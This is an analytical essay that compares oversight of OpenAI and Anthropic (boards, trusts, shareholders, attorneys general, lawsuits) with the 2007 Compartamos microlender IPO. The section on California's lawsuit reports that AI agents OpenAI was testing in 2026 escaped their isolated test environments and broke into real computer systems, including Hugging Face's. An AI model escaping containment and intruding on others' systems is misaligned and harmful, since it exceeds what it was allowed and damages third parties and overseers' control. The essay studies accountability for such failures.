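Suppose a lab has finished a model that would bring in $1 billion a month. The board decides to hold it back for six months because tests suggest it could help people carry out serious cyberattacks, but investors want it released immediately.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses a majority; the founders' votes normally decide the rest |
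| Who can remove them | The Foundation, or two-thirds of the other shares for up to a third of the board a year | The trust can remove the directors it elected; the founders' votes control the other seats |
| Who can replace or overrule the guardians | The Foundation's directors choose and remove one another | The trustees choose their successors; the founders and employees together can overrule the trust |

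OpenAI's charter forbids the directors from considering lost revenue when they decide a question of safety, so a lawsuit by investors over the delay would have little chance. The investors could try to remove two of the seven directors if Microsoft agreed, but the Foundation could replace them with people who also supported the delay.

Anthropic's directors would have more discretion. They would have to weigh the $6 billion against the danger, but could lawfully decide either way. If a shareholder sued, Delaware law would protect directors who were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a person of sound judgement might approve. Public shareholders could vote against the directors the trust had not chosen, but even if they all voted together, they would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%.

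If Anthropic's founders supported the delay, no shareholder vote could end it. If they opposed it, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three, as long as all four seats were filled and all four agreed. The founders would then need the employees' help to overrule the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* implies that employees paid in shares would tend to favour release. But some of these employees would have seen the test results and might be more worried than anyone else.

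Now suppose that management wants to release the model, the board agrees and only the guardians object. This is closer to what happened at Compartamos, where the managers favoured high rates and the owners with a social mission were supposed to restrain them. OpenAI's safety committee could halt the release itself. Anthropic's trustees could advise against the release and replace the directors they had elected, but they could not halt it themselves, and the model might already be on sale by the time the new directors met.

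The OpenAI committee that can halt a release has more formal power than Anthropic's trustees, but most of its members also sit on the company's board and would already have approved the release they were asked to stop. Anthropic's trustees are more detached from the company. They own no shares in it, and none of the directors the trust had appointed by early 2026 was also a trustee. It is difficult to say which arrangement would restrain a company better. OpenAI's is the stronger safeguard if the committee's members are willing to use their power, but they may hesitate because three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats within days.

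Investors at either lab could also pressure the board without voting by refusing to buy more shares, and engineers could do so by leaving for a rival. Fried and Reiter add that a delay at one or two labs may do the public little good, because companies without guardians will rush to sell whatever those labs hold back.

### Doubts about Anthropic's trustees

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is about pressure from investors and staff. Critics of Anthropic's trust have also asked whether the trustees have real power and whether they are the right people to use it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism, pointed out that the trust has to resist people with enormous financial incentives, and that even well-meaning lawyers could easily write an agreement that left it too weak to do so. It also cited OpenAI as evidence that real power in an AI company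 may differ from what its documents provide. In October 2026, loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, along with a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

According to loops, the September certificate no longer contains a rule that limited the trust's power. Under the certificate that Fried and Reiter studied, certain matters needed approval from either at least 61% of the board or the director elected by holders of preferred stock, a class sold to earlier investors. Four directors out of seven are only 57%, so the trust's appointees could not have decided those matters alone.

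The trustees' backgrounds are a more lasting concern. The prospectus describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In late October it had four members and an empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, unlike Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who was one of the first trustees in 2023. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

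The trust's job is to choose directors, and people who have run or overseen large institutions may be good at that. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* emphasises independence and describes arrangements that insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Trustees from outside the AI industry may also have fewer friends and former colleagues at the labs. But a decision to delay a model would depend on technical evidence, and the trustees would have to get much of it from Anthropic's staff. The social shareholders of Compartamos had a similar difficulty, because they relied on the managers to tell them what a lower interest rate would do.

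The board's safety and risk committee does not obviously make up for this. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members as Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so the committee that nominates its directors does not have to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee.

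Who sits on the trust may not matter much while the founders and trustees all agree. From 2000, independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had the right to protect the brand's social mission against its owner, Unilever, and for two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have predicted the dispute that came in 2021, when the directors decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the conflict that followed, and in 2022 it gave the licensee the permanent right to continue those sales.

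Anthropic's trust will matter most after the founders have gone. Once the Class F share lapses, the trust will still elect a majority of the board, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company from then on. The present trustees, or their successors, will choose the trustees who take over that role. Directors will serve three-year terms, and about a third of the seats will be up for election each year, so public shareholders will be able to replace the directors they elect only gradually.

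## What selling shares to the public changes

Once a company lists, it can no longer turn away investors who do not share its aims, because almost anyone can buy its shares. In MFTransparency's *What do IPOs bring to microfinance?* (2012), Chuck Waterfield gives this as his main concern about microlenders that list. He argues that private owners can agree on a maximum profit and admit only investors who accept it, but a listed lender may be unable to keep any such commitment. At both Compartamos and Anthropic, though, the earlier holders kept most of the votes, so public shareholders have to rely mainly on means other than voting to influence the company.

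### The offering of April 2007

InSight reports that ACCION and IFC put off selling any shares until Compartamos had its banking licence, to show regulators that they were committed. The bank then asked all its shareholders to sell together so that it could choose the method. A large international bank and a group of private funds were possible buyers. Compartamos preferred the stock exchange because a single big new owner might have changed how it was run, and perhaps its social mission. It also limited each buyer to a tenth of the offering, or about 3% of the bank.

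Credit Suisse, which managed the sale, first expected a price of 28 to 35 pesos a share. During a ten-day tour of the United States, Europe and Latin America, the bank's representatives held 54 private meetings with investors, and orders reached 13 times the number of shares on offer. The final price was 40 pesos, or $3.65. The 5,920 buyers included 158 institutions, more than half of them hedge funds. Seventy-two institutions asked for the maximum, but the average order filled was about 0.2% of Compartamos.

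Published accounts differ on the proceeds and on how much the share price rose on the first day. InSight puts the proceeds at $468.3 million, MicroCapital at $458 million, CGAP at about $450 million and Waterfield at $400 million. Fees may explain part of the gap. ACCION paid a little over 4% of its proceeds in fees, and at that rate $468 million would have left the sellers with about $448 million, close to CGAP's figure. CGAP reports a first-day rise of 22%, and InSight reports 32.3%. MicroCapital's report that the shares went from 40 to 53 pesos supports the higher figure. CGAP and InSight both cite Reuters stories from that day, so one of them may have used a price from earlier in the session.

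### The profits buyers were counting on

CGAP calculated that the buyers paid 27.1 times the bank's 2006 earnings, compared with averages of 19.9 for medium-sized US companies and 19.3 for the Mexican stock market. InSight gave a multiple of 24.2 for Compartamos and compared it, more flatteringly, with Mexican banks, which traded at 24.5 times earnings. At either multiple, the price made sense only if profits were going to grow.

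At 27.1 times earnings, $100 of shares came with a claim on about $3.70 of annual profit. The buyer could not collect any of that as dividends until 2010, because the banking licence ruled them out. To earn 12% a year over five years from a higher share price alone, she would need her $100 to become $176. If investors by then were paying only the Mexican average of 19.3 times earnings, her shares would need about $9.10 of annual profit behind them. Profit would have to grow to two and a half times its 2006 level, or by about 20% a year.

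CGAP concluded that the new shareholders would have little regard for any interest rate policy that did not maximize profits. CGAP was probably right about what they wanted, but they did not necessarily need higher rates. If lending grew by 30% a year for five years, it would reach 3.7 times its original level, and our buyer would still get her 12% even if profit per peso lent fell by a third. She could reasonably expect fast growth, because the number of borrowers had been growing by 46% a year since 2000. This helps explain how interest rates could fall after the listing without the shareholders rebelling. But the share price created pressure to lend quickly, which can also hurt borrowers if the lender becomes careless about who can repay.

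### Who controlled the bank afterwards

InSight gives each group's percentage of the shares before and after the sale.

| Holder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compartamos AC | 39.2% | 31.8% |
| ACCION | 18.1% | 9.0% |
| IFC | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| Directors, managers and other private Mexican investors | 32.2% | 21.2% |
| New investors | – | 29.9% |

The three social shareholders' combined stake fell from about 68% to just under 49%. CGAP thought they still had effective control whenever they voted together, and the arithmetic supports this. To defeat them, the private holders and thousands of new investors would all have had to vote the same way. If other shareholders owning 3% of the company had not voted, the social shareholders would have won.

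The listing did change which shareholders could form a majority together, however. Before it, the charity and ACCION, the pair most likely to favour borrowers, could have cut interest rates on their own. Afterwards they held only 40.8% between them and would have needed IFC's support and some abstentions. The charity could still form a majority, with 53%, by voting with the private Mexican holders, the managers and their fellow investors.

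InSight says that neither the bank's governance nor its business focus changed, because the new holdings were small. The original shareholders also had to wait six months before selling more shares, and for another 18 months they could sell only limited amounts. Spreading the shares widely protected the people already in control, but the bank had charged 86% interest under them, so borrowers gained little from that protection.

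In CGAP's view, the listing exposed a conflict of interest that had begun in 2000. It also brought in shareholders with much more to lose from a change of policy. The founding investors had paid about 1/250 of the offering price of 40 pesos. If a large rate cut had reduced the share price by two-thirds, their shares would still have been worth more than 80 times what they paid, while someone who bought at the offering would have lost two-thirds of her investment. Before 2007, the owners could have lowered rates for borrowers by giving up paper gains, but afterwards a large cut would have meant real losses for people who had just bought shares.

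### Gentera since the listing

Compartamos now belongs to Gentera, a listed group that also lends in Peru and sells insurance. In the table below, the 2006 figures come from InSight, the 2008 figures from MicroCapital, and the recent figures from Quartr's *Gentera (GENTERA) Q3 2025 earnings summary* and Gentera's own reports.

| | 2006 | 2008 | Latest comparable figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | 56% | 55% | 25.5% (third quarter of 2025) |
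| Return on assets | 23% | 19% | 7.6% (2025) |
| Borrowers | 616,500 | 1.2 million | 4.66 million (March 2026) |

Return on equity hardly moved in the first full year after the listing, so there is no sign that the new shareholders quickly forced it up. It has since more than halved. A bank can lower its return on equity by holding more capital, but that alone does not explain the decline, because Gentera's return on assets, meaning profit divided by everything the company owns, has also fallen by two-thirds.

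Some of the fall reflects the group's newer businesses. Banco Compartamos, the Mexican bank, reported a return on equity of 31.7% for the third quarter of 2025, down from 37.8% a year earlier. That is still about twice the 15% that Mexican banks normally earned in 2005, even though the bank says its capital is far above the legal minimum and its competitors' average.

Shareholders earned more despite thinner margins because lending grew. At the offering price, the whole bank was worth about 17 billion pesos, which implies a 2006 profit of some 630 million. According to Quartr's *Gentera (GENTERA) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), Gentera earned 8,520 million pesos in 2025, more than 13 times the 2006 figure before adjusting for inflation. Profit grew through more lending rather than a higher margin, roughly as it had to for the 2007 price to be justified, but this took much longer than the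 five years in the example.

The latest results are weaker. Gentera's third-quarter profit rose 8.6% from a year earlier to 2,342 million pesos (El Economista, *Gentera reportó utilidades por 2,342 millones de pesos en el tercer trimestre*, 2026), or $126 million (The Rio Times, *Gentera Profit Up 8.6% as Bad Loans Rise*, 2026). Profit for the first nine months rose 10.9% to 7,189 million pesos. The group served a record 6.87 million people in Mexico and Peru, including customers without loans. But the share of loans in arrears rose from 3.43% to 4.57%.

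Enrique Majós, the chief executive, responded by slowing the growth of lending, particularly in Mexico, and said the company was putting prudence ahead of growth. Management expects loans to grow by less than 10% in 2027 and hopes to return to faster growth in 2028, according to Quartr's *Gentera Q3 2026 earnings summary*. So a listed lender can ask its shareholders to be patient. This was a weak test of its mission, though, because lending less to people who may not repay is also good for profits. A harder test would be an interest rate cut that helped borrowers and permanently reduced shareholders' earnings.

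The company now pays out a larger part of its profit to shareholders. In 2006 it paid about a quarter as dividends. In early 2026 the board proposed paying out 45%, up from 40%. On the 2025 profit, that would be about 3.8 billion pesos.

The charity would receive nearly a third of this dividend, about 1.2 billion pesos ($65 million) a year, on shares that originally cost it perhaps $2.4 million. Simply Wall St (2025) lists a nonprofit, Promotora Social México, as Gentera's largest shareholder, with 32%. That is close to the 31.8% that Compartamos AC kept in 2007, and Waterfield describes Promotora as controlling the charity's gains from the listing, so this appears to be the same stake.

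BlackRock and Vanguard, two large US fund managers, seem to be the next biggest holders, with 4.0% and 2.6%. If so, ACCION and IFC must have sold most of the shares they kept in 2007. The charity no longer has the other two social shareholders beside it, but with 32% and no other large holder, it probably still has more influence than any other shareholder.

The charity's use of the money is less clear. Waterfield wrote in 2012 that Promotora Social México's website had no financial accounts and no details of any project it had funded, and that the charity had not answered his phone calls and emails. He did not accuse it of misusing anything. But he disliked a system in which some poor people paid high interest so that a charity could choose which other poor people to help, even if every peso went to good projects.

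### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, for a record $81.3 billion. The shares rose by as much as 34% when trading opened and closed just over $97, up about 17% (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price on first day*). The company had set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

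The shares sold were about 6% of the company, compared with 30% at Compartamos. Stan describes Anthropic as the seller, which suggests that most or all of the shares were new and that the company received the money. But she does not say how much of the total, if any, went to existing holders who sold shares. Only the money from new shares can pay for computing and research.

The offering price valued Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares at about $1.4 trillion. To match Compartamos's valuation of 27 times earnings, Anthropic would need an annual profit of about $52 billion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.2 billion, so at that rate it would fall well short even if it had no costs. But revenue is growing fast, from $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off charge, although Dina reports that it made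 a small operating profit in the second quarter.

Buyers of Compartamos shares were paying for a bank that already earned more than 50% a year on its capital, and they needed it to keep growing. Anthropic's buyers are relying on profits that mostly do not exist yet. They may expect to wait years for those profits, and some may believe that a reputation for safety will help the company win customers, so they will not necessarily be less patient than Compartamos's buyers. But they have more room to be disappointed, and disappointed shareholders are the most likely to demand changes.

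OpenAI has moved more slowly since it filed confidentially in June 2026. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the listing would be a milestone and "another fundraise", and that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March allowed it to choose when to list. Investors then valued the company at $852 billion, but its losses were widening and some investors were nervous about the departure of several executives. By the start of December, the listing was expected in the first half of 2027.

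Waterfield's complaint that Compartamos did not need to list in order to grow is much harder to make about the AI labs. The bank had more capital than it could use, while the labs spend money faster than they earn it. The labs therefore have a better reason to sell shares, but they will also depend more on what investors think of them.

### Pressure without a deciding vote

Lauren Burnhill, who led ACCION's side of the Compartamos offering, argued in a reply to Waterfield's essay that a listed company can stay true to its values. Directors make the company's decisions, she wrote, and shareholders who dislike those decisions will sell, so the share price will fall. The company can then reverse course in the hope that the price recovers, or make a better case for its strategy. But shareholders can also use this process to press a company they cannot outvote, since directors who care about the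 share price have a reason to give in.

One reason to care about the share price is that a lower price makes raising money more expensive for the current owners. Suppose Anthropic wanted another $80 billion. At $83 a share, it would have to issue about 960 million new shares, and the current owners would give up roughly 5% of the company. At half that price, it would have to issue twice as many, and they would give up about 10%. The special voting shares would protect the founders' and the trust's control in either case, but the founders' claim on future profits would shrink like the other current owners'. A board that expected to need money soon might hesitate to delay a model if it thought the delay would hurt the share price.

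Compartamos offers almost no evidence about this kind of pressure, because it did not need new capital in 2007. Gentera now pays a large part of its profit to shareholders, so it is unlikely to need their money badly. The clearest example is from before OpenAI's listing, when private investors made billions of dollars in funding conditional on its restructuring. Public shareholders each hold too little to negotiate such terms easily, but they can refuse to buy at the price a company hopes for.

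Staff who own shares have their own reasons to object when the price falls. An engineer with $3 million in shares loses $900,000 if the price drops by 30%, and may start listening to offers from rivals. The letter that brought back Sam Altman in 2023 showed how much power a lab's employees have when they threaten to leave together. Listing could make such a threat more likely, since staff can see every day what a cautious decision has cost them. But it could also make the threat less likely, because employees of a listed company can eventually sell some shares and put the money elsewhere, as ACCION did, so that one delayed product matters less to their wealth. Until Anthropic makes an unpopular decision, we can only guess which effect will be stronger there.

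The managers and directors of Compartamos had a lot at stake. But they also had votes, board seats and day-to-day control of the business, so it is impossible to say how much difference their concern for the share price made. They had supported high interest rates for years before the shares had a public price.

The influence of public shareholders is easier to see in the targets that Gentera gives them. For 2026, Quartr's summary lists a return on equity of 24% to 25%, earnings of at least 5.88 pesos a share and a net interest margin of about 41%. The margin is the interest the group earns minus what it pays for funding, as a percentage of its interest-earning assets. For 2027, management aims for a return on equity of around 23% or more. The summary lists no comparable target for what borrowers pay. Shareholders didn't have to win a vote to get these targets, but a manager who has set them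 has less freedom to cut interest rates, because missing one could lower the share price and damage her reputation.

Listed companies commonly set such targets, which can include restraint as well as profit. Gentera, for example, also told investors to expect slower lending. An AI lab could similarly announce in advance how long it will test each model, so that investors would know about the delay before buying shares. The lab would find it harder to keep to its testing schedule if it had also promised a release date.

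Shareholders can also sue. Lawsuits seem to have had no part in keeping rates high at Compartamos, where a 55% return on capital gave the owners little reason to complain. At the AI labs, charters and Delaware law give directors legal protection against claims that they gave too much weight to safety. But a company listed in the United States can also be sued by investors who say it misled them. A public benefit corporation must tell the truth to buyers of its shares like any other company, and its mission is no defence if it does not. Fear of such suits might make a lab reluctant to discuss dangers it has found. It could equally help the public by discouraging a lab from hiding a failed safety test to protect a launch. If the lab's shares later collapsed, shareholders could sue it for hiding the result, even if they had wanted the launch.

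## Regulators, courts, competitors and public criticism

Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, but a Compartamos borrower had no similar remedy if she thought her loan cost too much. She depended on critics, rival lenders or Mexican officials to push the price down. OpenAI has faced stronger outside pressure, because US states supervise charities and two attorneys general could have gone to court to stop its restructuring.

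### Yunus and the press

Compartamos's most prominent critic, Muhammad Yunus, was also the best-known person in microlending, having won the Nobel Peace Prize with Grameen Bank only months before Compartamos listed. Yunus and others thought Compartamos no better than an old-fashioned loan shark, according to *In microfinance, can greed be good?* (2008), an Economist article published in the Star Tribune. The article gave Compartamos's interest rate as at least 79%. A New York Times article from the same year, summarised by MicroCapital, put the average at about 90% including tax. The two figures agree if the lower one excludes tax, since 15% value added tax raises 79% to 91%.

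The Economist was milder than Yunus. It accepted that profiting from the poor can be wrong when a lender expects that borrowers won't be able to repay, but Compartamos reported few defaults and satisfied customers. This test is narrow, because a lender with little competition can overcharge people who repay every week. Compartamos's critics mostly accused it of overcharging, not of trapping borrowers in loans they could not afford.

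The bank defended its strategy in public and did not apologise for its profits. It said that it did not aim to serve the very poorest, and that they would be better off with income support from the state. It also promised to be open about interest rates and other charges. About 60,000 clients took one of its financial literacy courses in 2007, a small minority of the more than 900,000 clients it had by the middle of 2008.

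Yunus had meanwhile begun to argue for "social business", meaning companies that cover their costs but pay no dividends. The Economist saw this as a step towards Compartamos's way of thinking. But the dispute was largely about who should own the surplus, and the two sides still disagreed about that as much as before. The criticism damaged the bank's reputation among development organisations, but none of the critics could vote at its meetings or give it orders.

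### What Mexican law required

Mexican officials had legal powers over lenders, mainly to make them disclose prices. Mexico has no general ceiling on bank interest rates. A transparency law of June 2007, which replaced one from 2004, requires lenders to publish the total annual cost of a loan, or CAT by its Spanish initials. The CAT is the yearly rate at which the borrower's payments, discounted back to the day she took out the loan, add up to the sum she received. It includes compulsory fees, but lenders advertise it without value added tax.

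Waterfield's analysis of a 3,000-peso loan shows how much difference this makes. Before tax, the borrower paid about 217.50 pesos a week for 16 weeks, which works out to interest of 1.8% a week on the balance she still owed. Compounded over 52 weeks, that gives a CAT of about 153%, for a loan that Compartamos quoted at 4% a month. The loan dates from around 2010, so the bank was still quoting a flat monthly rate after three years of the new law.

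CONDUSEF, Mexico's consumer agency for financial services, handles complaints, checks contracts and advertising, and publishes comparisons between lenders. It can fine lenders that break the disclosure rules, but it cannot order a lender to lower a very high price that it has disclosed. The central bank has some legal authority over interest rates and fees but does not appear to have used it to cap what microlenders charge.

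In 2014 Mexico's Supreme Court went further than regulators by holding that a judge who finds the interest on a promissory note usurious must reduce it, even if the borrower has not asked. But this helps only borrowers whose cases reach a court. Most Compartamos clients repaid, and when one could not, the rest of her group usually covered the shortfall.

Politicians have also tried to limit bank charges. In November 2018 senators from Morena, the party of the incoming president, proposed abolishing a range of bank fees. Bank shares fell sharply, the president-elect distanced himself from the idea and the bill did not pass. The bill covered fees, so it would have done little to reduce the interest on a microloan. Peru, where Gentera also lends, has capped interest rates on consumer and small business loans since 2021.

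None of the main accounts of the listing reports that a Mexican regulator fined Compartamos for its interest rates or ordered it to cut them. Regulators had given it a banking licence less than a year before the listing, and the bank seems to have had little trouble with them. "The better regulated our markets are, the better it is for our business," an employee told Latin America Bureau about five years after the listing. Rules on capital and disclosure help a large lender attract deposits, and smaller rivals may struggle to comply.

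### Why the rates fell

Compartamos's prices did come down, although no single measure runs from the listing to the present.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 2001 | 115% | Interest rate, possibly including tax |
| 2005 | 86.3% | Portfolio yield, before tax |
| 2008 | 79% | Interest rate, apparently before tax |
| Late 2010 | 68% | Average interest rate, before tax |
| 2026 (target) | About 41% | Net interest margin of the whole Gentera group |

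The last figure can't be compared directly with the others, because it excludes Gentera's funding costs and includes its business in Peru. If funding cost the group 13.6 cents per dollar lent, as it cost Compartamos in 2005, its interest income would be roughly 55%. That is a guess, but it suggests that the price of borrowing has fallen by about a third since the listing and is still high.

Competition is the usual explanation for lower rates, but there is evidence that it was not the main cause in the early years. The Star Tribune counted seven new regulated microlenders that had entered the Mexican market since Compartamos began to pursue profit, many with money from commercial investors. CGAP had expected competition to bring rates down, and later admitted that it had been optimistic about how quickly this would happen. Five years after the listing, Compartamos still had more than half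 of its home market and estimated that it had reached only 14% of its potential customers there. With so many people left to serve, a new lender could grow without undercutting anyone. In Karlan and Zinman's experiment, borrowers who responded to lower rates also did not seem to be leaving other lenders.

Public criticism probably did not start the decline in interest rates, which had been falling for several years before the listing. The cuts in the experiment also began in May 2007, before most of the critical articles appeared. Criticism may have encouraged the bank to keep cutting rates or made the cuts harder to reverse, but there is no good way to measure that.

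The rate fell by about 18 points between 2005 and late 2010, and cheaper funding can explain only part of that. Borrowing for nothing would have saved Compartamos only 13.6 cents per dollar lent. Larger loans do not seem to have contributed, because the average loan hardly changed in pesos over those years.

The bank's own interests are a simpler explanation, since its experiment had shown that it could cut rates without losing profit. Gentera's return on assets has also fallen sharply since then, and shareholders have come to accept the lower return. Competition probably had more to do with this later decline, when borrowers had more lenders to choose from, but no published study separates the effect of competition from that of the group's newer, less profitable businesses.

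### How OpenAI's first plan failed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a wealthy minority shareholder, much like Compartamos AC after 2000.

OpenAI needed more than its investors' agreement to restructure. A charity's beneficiaries usually have no right to sue over how it uses its assets, so a state attorney general acts for them. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation whose mission is to benefit all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore represented all of humanity in the review, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. California's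 attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because the nonprofit held its assets and did its work in California. No official seems to have had a similar role when Compartamos AC sold its loans.

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports about the plan and more than two months before OpenAI published it. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Bonta's office was also investigating, and it received a petition against the plan. In the spring of 2025 a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking both officials to intervene. A separate coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, included more than 50 nonprofits, labour groups and philanthropic organisations.

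On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, mentioned "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Tech Brew's *What OpenAI’s profit pivot might mean for its future* also lists the former employees' campaign and a lawsuit by Elon Musk as sources of pressure. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had followed the case closely, said the reversal surprised her.

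The attorneys general probably mattered most, because they could have taken OpenAI to court while billions of dollars in funding depended on finishing the restructuring by the end of the year. Jennings's office says OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. The campaigners had no comparable power, but they supplied legal arguments and made it politically harder for two elected officials to let the plan proceed without scrutiny. Yunus had at least as much public standing as OpenAI's critics, but there was no Mexican official he could have petitioned in the same way.

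OpenAI gave way on control but did not accept its critics' view of the law. Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that many of the petition's arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It added that it was meeting its legal obligations and would continue to do so.

Negotiations continued until October. Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, and Jennings said the next day in a statement that she did not object. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions. The most important were the nonprofit's power to appoint the company's board and its safety committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI also agreed to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware does not require of public benefit corporations. Non-independent directors, including Sam Altman, may not sit on the audit, pay or nominations committees.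 The campaigners still thought the restructuring went against the charity's mission, but considered it a substantial improvement on the December plan.

### What the attorneys general can inspect and enforce

California Department of Justice (2025), a six-page agreement, sets out the state's rights. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations. It must also send Bonta the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, and warn the office before making any material change to the committee's authority.

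The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a weakening of its special shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that lacks material facts does not count as filed. Bonta can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

Bonta is entitled to three weeks' notice of a proposal but cannot veto it. If he disliked one, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court, and three weeks is a short time to prepare such a case. The superior court in San Francisco has jurisdiction over disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement does not expressly allow officials to test a model or enter a data centre.

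The attorneys general also have their ordinary powers over the nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain, they could in principle intervene if its directors kept people on the company's board who were undermining the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Under the December plan, only the company's shareholders could have enforced its public benefit. The old structure gave officials wider authority, since the nonprofit itself ran the business, but it did not require anyone to meet them regularly. Chan Loui told Tech Brew in May that she would ideally like an outside body to monitor the nonprofit's board. The two attorneys general's offices now come closest to that, though they have many other responsibilities.

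Other critics thought the officials had settled for too little. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports the view of experts and advocates that the nonprofit was only nominally in control and that the company could end up making the decisions. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 looks like such evidence, but it weakens his point only slightly because the decision lasted just five days.

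Delaware hired Moelis, but that does not necessarily resolve Aguilar and Bracy's complaint that no independent appraiser had confirmed the value of the nonprofit's stake. Jennings's announcement says that she worked to ensure fair treatment for the nonprofit, but gives neither a valuation nor Moelis's conclusions. California's agreement presents the fairness of the price as something OpenAI had told the state, and says that Bonta was relying on OpenAI's information. If that information turned out to be incomplete, he could argue that his promise not to object no longer held. According to Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI has since asked him for an independent valuation before OpenAI lists its shares, and for a check on whether the Foundation is keeping its commitments.

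### California's lawsuit

When California Attorney General Bonta announced the deal on OpenAI's recapitalization, he called his review a robust investigation and said he had won concessions that put safety first (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Just over a year later, he sued OpenAI for endangering the public.

During the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environments and broke into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit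 against both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group followed in mid-November.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The state blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

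California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) likewise says that OpenAI misled and endangered the public. As described so far, the case does not depend on the October 2025 agreement, and Bonta could have made such claims against a company that had never had a nonprofit parent. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Altman personally under similar laws, over harm to ChatGPT's users.

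The agreement was supposed to keep Bonta informed without a lawsuit. If his account is right, quarterly meetings and a promise of timely information were not enough once the information could hurt the company. The alleged failures also involved how OpenAI tested its models, an area where the attorneys general had insisted on protecting the authority of the nonprofit's safety committee. The case may show whether the committee did not know about the weaknesses or knew and did not get them fixed in time.

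Another advantage of general laws on nuisance and deception is that they apply to Anthropic too, which has no charity for an attorney general to supervise. By September, Bonta's office was "looking very closely" at both labs, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026).

### Musk's case and what the jury left undecided

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, meaning they had taken money given for one purpose and used it for another, and of enriching themselves unjustly. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board and award about $150 billion, which would go to charity rather than to Musk.

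OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever. Altman and Brockman told the court that Musk had wanted control of the company, left when he could not have it, and sued only after starting a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and begun selling the Picassos.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims, including the one against Microsoft.

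Musk had three years to sue. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so his claims had to date from after 5 August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit business in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps as a result. His claim about the caps was weak, since OpenAI appears to have loosened them in 2023 and abolished them only in 2025. The judge had twice declined to settle the timing before trial because it depended on disputed facts.

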